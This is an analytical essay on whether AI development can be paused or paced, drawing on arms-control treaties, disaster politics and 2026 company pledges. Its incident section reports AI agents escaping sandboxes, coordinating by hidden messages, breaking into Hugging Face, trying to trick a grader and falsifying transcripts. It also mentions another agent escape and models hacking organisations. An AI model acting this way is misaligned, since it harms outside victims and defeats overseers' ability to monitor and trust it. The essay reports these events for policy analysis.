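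The interim agreement ran for five years and the ABM Treaty for 30. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow work on defences in space. President George W. Bush considered it a relic of the Cold War that prevented the United States from defending itself against countries such as North Korea. He withdrew the United States from it in June 2002, after giving six months' notice.

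### What the cases have in common

The table separates the failed moratorium from the test ban that followed it, because the same governments were trying to restrain the same weapons.

| | Battleships, 1922 | All nuclear tests, 1958 | Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Missile defences, 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why both sides wanted to stop | Cost, after an expensive war | Fallout and world opinion | Fallout, fear of war, worry about new nuclear states | Cost, doubts about the technology, fear of a larger missile race |
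| What each could see | Ships under construction | Most explosions, but not all small underground ones | Explosions, from a distance | Launch sites and radars |
| How they could still compete | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft | Laboratory work and preparing for new tests | Underground tests | More warheads on each missile |
| How long it lasted | Almost 15 years | Almost 3 years | More than 60 years so far | 30 years |

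The deals that lasted longest let each side's armed forces continue with something they cared about. This made the deals easier to accept, since the Joint Chiefs would probably have fought a test ban that also stopped underground tests. But it also made the deals weaker, because how much a deal slows a race depends on what the sides compete on next.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let s be the share of dangerous progress that comes from the activity the deal forbids, r the fraction of the freed money and staff that moves to permitted activities, and e how productive those resources are there compared with before. The deal then slows dangerous progress by

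s × (1 − re).

Suppose an AI pause forbids large training runs, which account for 60% of dangerous progress (s = 0.6). Developers move 80% of the freed resources into research on better methods (r = 0.8), where those resources are half as productive (e = 0.5). Progress slows by 36%, but it would slow by only 12% if the resources were as productive as before. These numbers are invented, but the test ban shows why e matters. Underground tests were a good substitute for atmospheric ones in designing weapons, so e was high and the treaty did very little to limit the arms race. Underground tests released little fallout, however, so e was close to zero for fallout and the treaty reduced it a great deal.

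A pause in AI would likewise need a safer outlet for competition. Companies could, for example, compete to sell existing models or make them cheaper to run. But making models cheaper to run frees chips for other purposes, and some cost-cutting methods also help train stronger models.

Where the limits in the table ended, it was because a government no longer wanted them and openly left. None ended because one side caught the other cheating in secret, so better inspections would not have prevented this. The consequences then depended on how quickly the departing side could gain an advantage. Japan gave two years' notice, so its rivals could begin preparing battleships of their own. The Soviet Union gave a day's notice in 1961 and was ready to test, while the United States needed two weeks to carry out a small explosion. A developer whose chips stay switched on for other work could presumably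 restart a training run in days. Parties to an AI pause might therefore want a long notice period, backed by some physical obstacle to restarting quickly. Like the Joint Chiefs, they might also want the right to stay ready to resume, although that would let everyone exit faster.

### Where AI differs

In 1921, stopping battleship construction saved governments money. Their navies were the only customers for battleships, and a battleship earned nothing once built. AI companies also spend enormous sums to compete, but they earn revenue from their models, which many other businesses use. During a pause they would save money on new data centres but lose sales of the models they had expected to train. If customers stopped paying more for better models, the companies would be in a position more like that of the navies after the war.

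Civilian uses complicated the earlier negotiations too. Hughes left aircraft unrestricted because they had civilian uses. During the test ban talks, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an exception for peaceful explosions and hoped to dig a new Panama Canal with nuclear bombs. A White House official pointed out that a canal would take dozens or hundreds of explosions, more than any test ban could allow. Giving up the idea was relatively painless because nobody depended on nuclear excavation for a living, whereas millions of people already use AI.

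Private ownership of AI changes who has to agree to a pause. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because the government had ordered them, although he needed the Senate to approve a treaty. A president who wants to stop an AI company's training run needs either legal authority or the company's consent. The company's executives, investors and staff may have reasons to lobby against a pause. Military leaders lobbied against arms control in the 1960s, but they answered to the president.

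A second difference is that AI is software. When a navy cuts up a battleship, observers can watch, and the navy would need years to replace it. No inspector can be sure that a company deleting a model hasn't kept a hidden copy. An agreement on AI would therefore do better to restrict chips and training than to demand that anyone destroy finished models. The agreements of 1972 similarly limited launchers and interceptors instead of trying to count everything a missile might carry.

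AI also changes faster than negotiators usually work. The Washington conference took under three months, the 1972 agreements took two and a half years, and the test ban took almost five years from the opening of the Geneva talks. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a compute limit chosen on the first day of talks would allow runs with about a third more effective compute after three months, about 16 times more after two and a half years, and more than 180 times more after almost five. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the Washington conference, or the Moscow talks of July 1963, which took only days because the text was ready. They could also write yearly reductions in the limit into the agreement, which the battleship and missile negotiators did not need to do.

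### Are these cases a fair sample?

Historians and advocates remember treaties better than failed conferences, so a list of famous successes is little help in estimating the odds that an attempt will work. Suppose every success limited weapons that were easy to count, but only three of 20 serious attempts to limit such weapons had worked. An attempt to limit countable weapons would then have had only a 15% chance of success.

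The high cost of weapons and the difficulty of hiding them were not enough to secure an agreement while one major power preferred to race. Hughes recalled in his speech that the 1899 Hague conference met because the Russian emperor was alarmed by the "crushing burden" of arms, but produced only a resolution. A second conference, in 1907, did no better. Navies were already expensive, and battleships were as hard to hide as in 1921, but the German government had declared itself absolutely opposed to discussing disarmament. By 1921 Germany had lost the war and most of its fleet, and the remaining naval powers had reasons to be on better terms. The failed proposals to ban hydrogen bomb tests and multiple warheads also suggest that being able to detect violations is not enough, since monitors could probably have checked compliance with both.

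The objection also applies to how much the successful deals achieved, because states may mainly sign away what they did not much want. Hughes gave up bases that Congress would not fund. The Soviet Union accepted limits on defences after it had begun to doubt them, and Congress soon closed the one American site the treaty allowed. If states gave up little they wanted in these cases, the deals are poor evidence that rivals will give up something they badly want, and many governments and companies badly want more capable AI.

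The Washington treaty fits this explanation less well than the others. The United States scrapped ships on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Japan accepted a permanent disadvantage in battleships. Even when both sides partly doubt that a weapon will work, it can be hard for one side to give it up alone, because the other might build it and make it work. A treaty that removes this fear has an effect, although nobody can measure how many missile defences it prevented.

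Selection can also make the record look too bleak. If the U-2 had not been shot down, the Paris summit might have produced a broader test ban in 1960, and historians would now see its success as inevitable. We cannot estimate the probability of an AI agreement from three successes and a few well-documented failures. They are better evidence of which kinds of deal to prepare, because the deals that lasted limited something visible and did not require either side to admit inspectors to places it wanted to keep secret.

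## Do accidents and scares open windows?

A prepared deal is useful only when governments want one, and many people who favour an AI pause expect an accident or near miss to bring that about. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have made governments more willing to agree to the test ban. The AI race provided its own test of this idea in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. The incident alarmed people who build frontier models, but there is little sign that it changed public opinion, and by late September Congress had done little in response.

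### What disasters usually change

*After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most natural disasters and industrial accidents change which issues dominate discussion among those who make policy in the relevant area.

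Changing the rules is harder. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland shows several disasters that led to new policy, including the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. He says he knows of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy. Hurricanes hit the United States in most years, so the great majority evidently had less influence. In his model, the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spreads, and which groups mobilise afterwards.

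Often some of those groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, campaigners might argue that all tankers are unsafe, while the shipping company blames one careless crew.

Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that someone can fix it. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

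Downs didn't say how quickly attention fades, and the speed varies a good deal. Attention to the atomic bomb was fading within a year of Hiroshima, whereas further spills helped sustain interest in oil spills until the Oil Pollution Act passed. Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes people create while attention is high usually outlive it. So even a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if someone uses it to create an agency or programme.

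### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a government to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges help for the affected country. The notification convention came into force in October.

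That is extremely fast for a treaty, but the negotiators had a head start. Following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and Chernobyl led governments to turn that advice into obligations.

Rules on reactor safety took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident, and it came into force in 1996. It relied on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties for a poor one. The quick agreements had asked governments only to share information and help each other, while safety standards could force a country to spend a lot of money on its power stations or close them.

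If AI follows the same pattern, the first agreements after an accident will be about reporting incidents, and limits on training will come years later, if at all. A duty to report could still help a later pause by getting governments used to telling each other about their AI projects.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents with reduced safeguards, in isolated virtual computers, and intended them to work separately. Some of their tasks seemed impossible, and agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In the days after 8 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

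OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They think the agents' main goal was to learn how an automated grader worked in order to trick it into passing them.

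According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or the availability of its products. The cheating did not improve the agents' scores, because the grader never made the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at the company saw some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its role the next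 day.

Other developers disclosed incidents of their own, and Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls the Hugging Face attack the most prominent of many recent hacks.

This was an odd focusing event by Birkland's criteria. It got a lot of coverage, but nobody died, the damage was small, and the victims were technology companies. Most of the people it mobilised worked in the industry responsible for it.

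The contest over expanding or containing the issue was also unusual. OpenAI expanded it by calling the incident a "warning shot" for the world and listing "pacing capabilities when needed" among the ways to prevent another. But OpenAI was also the main source of the facts. The investigators spent six days at its offices and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, which might show where the behaviour came from.

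A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, which could take weeks or months. Public attention may have moved on by then.

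### What was already moving

Some of what people attribute to the Hugging Face incident began before it. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The scare that prompted the most visible government response was therefore a demonstration of what a model could do, three months before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

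The employees' petition to the US government is harder to attribute to the incident. It was public by the end of July, at most ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role. People at rival companies had probably started work on it before that disclosure, and OpenAI helped shape the wording. The incident may still have persuaded some employees to sign.

The incident had a clearer effect on OpenAI. The company locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, so this was a change in what he would say publicly.

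### Public opinion

Americans were already worried before the incident. Pew Research Center asked about the speed of AI five months before it (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and AP-NORC, a polling centre, asked a similar question two months after it (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The closest pair of polls on whether care matters more than speed is a Fox News poll (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

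| Question | Before the incident | After the incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast is AI moving? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure (Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow (Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults) |
| Does care matter more than speed? | 80% preferred careful development, 20% rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, December 2025, registered voters) | 73% put safe development first, 23% staying ahead of the world (The Straits Times, September 2026, 1,277 adults) |

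Neither pair shows a rise. The figures in the first pair are about equal, but Pew counted people who were not sure, while the September results include almost none. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65% in September. This doesn't show that concern fell, because people who are unsure may well choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. The second pair compares voters with all adults, and the questions were worded differently.

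Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. If both polls were about the same size, sampling error alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose more, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But that rise took place over almost two years, most of which came before the incident.

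Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident. Earlier that month a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and Amodei had called for pacing. Alberto thinks the resignation made safety concerns mainstream. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the subject was still in the public eye two months after OpenAI's disclosure, apparently because of new events.

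Polls show how worried the public is more clearly than what it would accept. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, or if it slowed down by less than its lead.

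None of these questions mentioned the economic cost of slowing down. Axios notes that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. The public may still be in the second, alarmed stage of Downs's cycle, and support for a pause could fall once people learn what it would do to their pensions.

### Congress, regulators and the states

The alarm crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, both called for federal action, but The Straits Times reported in late September that little had followed and that the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That same month, several company leaders signed an accord with him to police themselves.

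The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has also been investigating AI developers. These investigations can lead to penalties for past conduct, but the commission's ordinary powers do not include capping the size of training runs.

California and New York had acted before the incident. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. If other states now copy them, the incident may have helped, but lawmakers would be using a solution that already existed.

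The midterm elections of 3 November gave voters a poor way to ask for a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so people who wanted restraint had no obvious party to vote for. Data centres were a bigger issue in many races, partly because of their noise, and a candidate could win votes by opposing one without having any view on how its chips should be used. The members elected also do not take their seats until January 2027.

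Local opposition might slow the race anyway. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres. If opponents blocked construction, they would restrict American compute but not China's, the kind of one-sided slowdown Shulman warns against.

### Did the near miss work?

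For years, people who wanted to slow AI down relied mostly on arguments about future systems. Then AI agents did something dangerous that no one had told them to do, and within weeks the head of OpenAI was talking about pacing. Axios wrote that momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached a "historic tipping point". This is a large change from 2023, when the labs ignored the open letter. The investigation also set a small precedent for outside access, since OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

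Alberto, by contrast, sees in the same events a frightened industry facing unfrightened governments in Washington and Beijing, and guesses that no slowdown will happen. The record up to early autumn supports him on binding limits. The incident may have made the companies more inclined toward joint restraint, but it gave nobody new authority to impose it and provided only a little practice in checking compliance.

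However, it is too early to call the scare a failure. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill, even though the bill existed beforehand, and Congress had no comparably developed plan for an AI pause in July. The delay matters more for AI than it did for oil because AI systems, unlike oil tankers, can become several times as powerful while Congress debates.

### The danger of waiting for a scare

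An accident can be too small to persuade anyone or too large to recover from, and nobody chooses the size. Suppose governments act only after an accident that does harm of at least A, and society cannot recover from harm above B. Suppose also that accidents follow a power law, so that an accident ten times as harmful is 10^α times as rare. The chance that the first persuasive accident is also an unrecoverable one is then

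(A/B)^α.

If B is 100 times A and α is 1, this chance is 1%. If large accidents are more common, with α at 0.5, the chance is 10%. If governments also become harder to alarm, and A rises tenfold while B stays the same, it reaches about 32%. These numbers are invented, and even a power law fitted to past accidents could badly understate the danger from more capable models.

People may be getting harder to alarm. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* uses the Covid pandemic to argue that misinformation and political polarisation have weakened the effect of focusing events. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Later models may be better at hiding what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined.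 The falsifications they found were small in scale and aimed at fooling the grader, not people.

Blame may also fall on a single company. OpenAI had missed warnings and connected supposedly isolated machines to a shared service, so a reasonable person could conclude that it should test more carefully. Whether the hacks came from negligence or from uncontrollable technology matters a great deal for someone who wants a pause, although Alberto thinks it is irrelevant. The remedy for negligence is better security or a fine, and developers can accept both and keep racing. OpenAI's warning that other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities is a better argument for rules that cover everyone.

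A scare can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Thomas A. Birkland found that the focus on terrorism after 11 September 2001 reduced attention to natural disasters, which helped weaken the emergency services that failed after Hurricane Katrina, according to his Scholars Strategy Network page. In the October poll on AI, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A government responding to those voters might spend more on cyber defence without slowing AI development.

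A scare might even speed up development, as the first Soviet atomic test led the United States to speed up its work on the hydrogen bomb. A model that can break into a company's systems without human direction is frightening, but an intelligence agency may also want one before its rivals have it. The scare would then make AI seem more valuable as well as more dangerous, as Aschenbrenner expects. Sharing the evidence with the rival government could help, because both governments would then learn that the builders had lost control of their own agents, which is harder to see as an advantage.

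## Can the companies slow down together?

AI companies could stop without a government order. Biologists did so in 1974, and advocates of restraint by AI developers often cite them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their own work, but both were still improving their models faster than a year earlier. They have not agreed to slow down together, partly because American competition law may forbid it.

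### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about accidentally making a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, but not other work with the technique. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria.

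The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, turned their conclusions into rules for the laboratories it funded. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium.

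The moratorium held for reasons that had little to do with enforcement. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Many depended on the same funder, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would probably have struggled to publish the results. Nobody was selling anything made with the technique yet. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, which commercialized it, wasn't founded until 1976. The scientists also agreed to give up only a short list of experiments, and only until a meeting that was already planned.

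Frontier AI has few developers too, but their money comes from competing investors and customers, and a developer that broke a pause could sell the result. Their closest equivalent to a common funder is a common chip supplier. Berg himself had doubts about repeating Asilomar. In a 2008 Nature essay, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

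### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint halt by AI companies is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It makes the pause depend on test results:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
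4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes this plan from an ordinary safety policy. A developer that stops alone falls behind, so it has a reason not to look too hard for failures. If its rivals must stop as well, it loses less by reporting a failure honestly. But a rival must then stop because of a failure that wasn't its own, and it will want to argue that its work isn't related.

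Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett think the idea is promising but see antitrust law as a major obstacle. The obstacle is greatest for the second and third versions, which rely on an agreement between competitors.

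When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no agreement required any other company to stop anything, which shows how far the industry was from this scheme. Other companies did react. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is close to the principle behind the third step.

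### From pledges to delays

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it called for a coordinated pause instead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on a software blog, dismisses the June position as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. But a company in a stag hunt, which would prefer to pause if its rivals did too, would take the same position, so the position alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

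In July, employees of the frontier developers published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that month (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) and later passed 1,200. Amodei's September essay links to the letter and borrows its name.

OpenAI then began slowing and pausing work on its own. In August it slowed the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*. Axios reported that the company had paused one stage of training for two weeks. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

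In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators, coordination among democracies and a wider international deal. He based the first on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

The replies offered more support for the idea than commitments to act on it. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, but did not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared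 rules for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher, with people still taking part in the self-improvement loop, among the company's main goals.

### Anthropic's delays and its proposed law

The companies went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announces several delays. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few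 months apart.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

Its most original measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which nobody there may use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company and let a qualified agency extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out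 of control.

The comparison is a good one, because a fixed wait costs more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. If the company has to use the old model for the first w days, and the work would have lasted at least that long anyway, the next model arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model speeds up research by half (s = 1.5), a 14-day wait delays the next model by about five days and a 75-day wait delays it by 25. If it makes research three times as fast, the delays are about nine and 50 days. The rule would therefore cause little delay now and more during rapid recursive self-improvement, without anyone having to adjust it.

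Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the waits assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
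| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pre-training that made headlines sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He wants a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

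A waiting period is also easier to check than a general speed limit. Inspectors would need to know when a model finished training and who used it for what in the following weeks, but they wouldn't have to measure a rate of improvement. The exemption for safety research is awkward, because work to make a model more reliable could count as safety research or as a way to make it more useful, and at present Anthropic decides which.

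### OpenAI's proposed limits

Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also signed on 30 November, argues instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman commented that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026).

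The metric would be perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of L means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−L, so lower scores are better.

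The scores and capabilities below come from OpenAI, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. The probabilities follow from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
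| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities but doesn't know which. |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. A compute limit gradually becomes useless as better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, but a perplexity limit would still apply. A member of METR's staff, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

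Scores per token are hard to compare between companies, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with −ln p summing to 100 over the whole passage. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 145, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects new dangers. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem, provided everyone used the same test passages and nobody had trained on them.

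A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They also note, as Pachocki does, that the score doesn't reflect anything developers do to a model after pre-training. They conclude that a limit would help, but less than other ways of pacing.

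OpenAI leaves the most important terms open. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### What binds the companies

Nothing announced on 30 November binds a company to a rival, and most of it doesn't bind anyone.

| Measure | Status at the end of November | Who could detect a breach |
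| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Its own decision, in effect | Evaluators who can see its training records |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its own decision, which it calls an experiment | Evaluators who can see how staff use its models |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Its own decision, in effect | Anyone |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary promises, partly carried out | The evaluators themselves |
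| A 60–90 day wait for all frontier companies | A proposal that needs an act of Congress | An agency, if Congress gives it the job |
| Common limits on capability | A proposal without a first limit | Undecided |

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. But Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic still decides when its precautions are good enough to resume.

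The evaluators could make such promises easier to believe if they really get the same access as employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says that neither has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. California's law can hold a developer to the safety plan it publishes. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for that law separate from its main safety policy, so a court may be unable to enforce the stricter promises.

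### Development sped up anyway

Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. That awkward timing is at least some evidence that the company's evaluators can publish unwelcome results.

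Six weeks is not much compared with a change of that size. If a company works twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks, it makes as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92, which is still 77% more than it made the year before. This example assumes that all work stops, whereas Anthropic stopped only pre-training.

OpenAI's perplexity results also improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could lead to many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027.

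The companies kept releasing products too. Anthropic released one model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before its shares started trading. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google continues while OpenAI and Anthropic wait, the developers that worry most will lose ground to the others, as Shulman warned.

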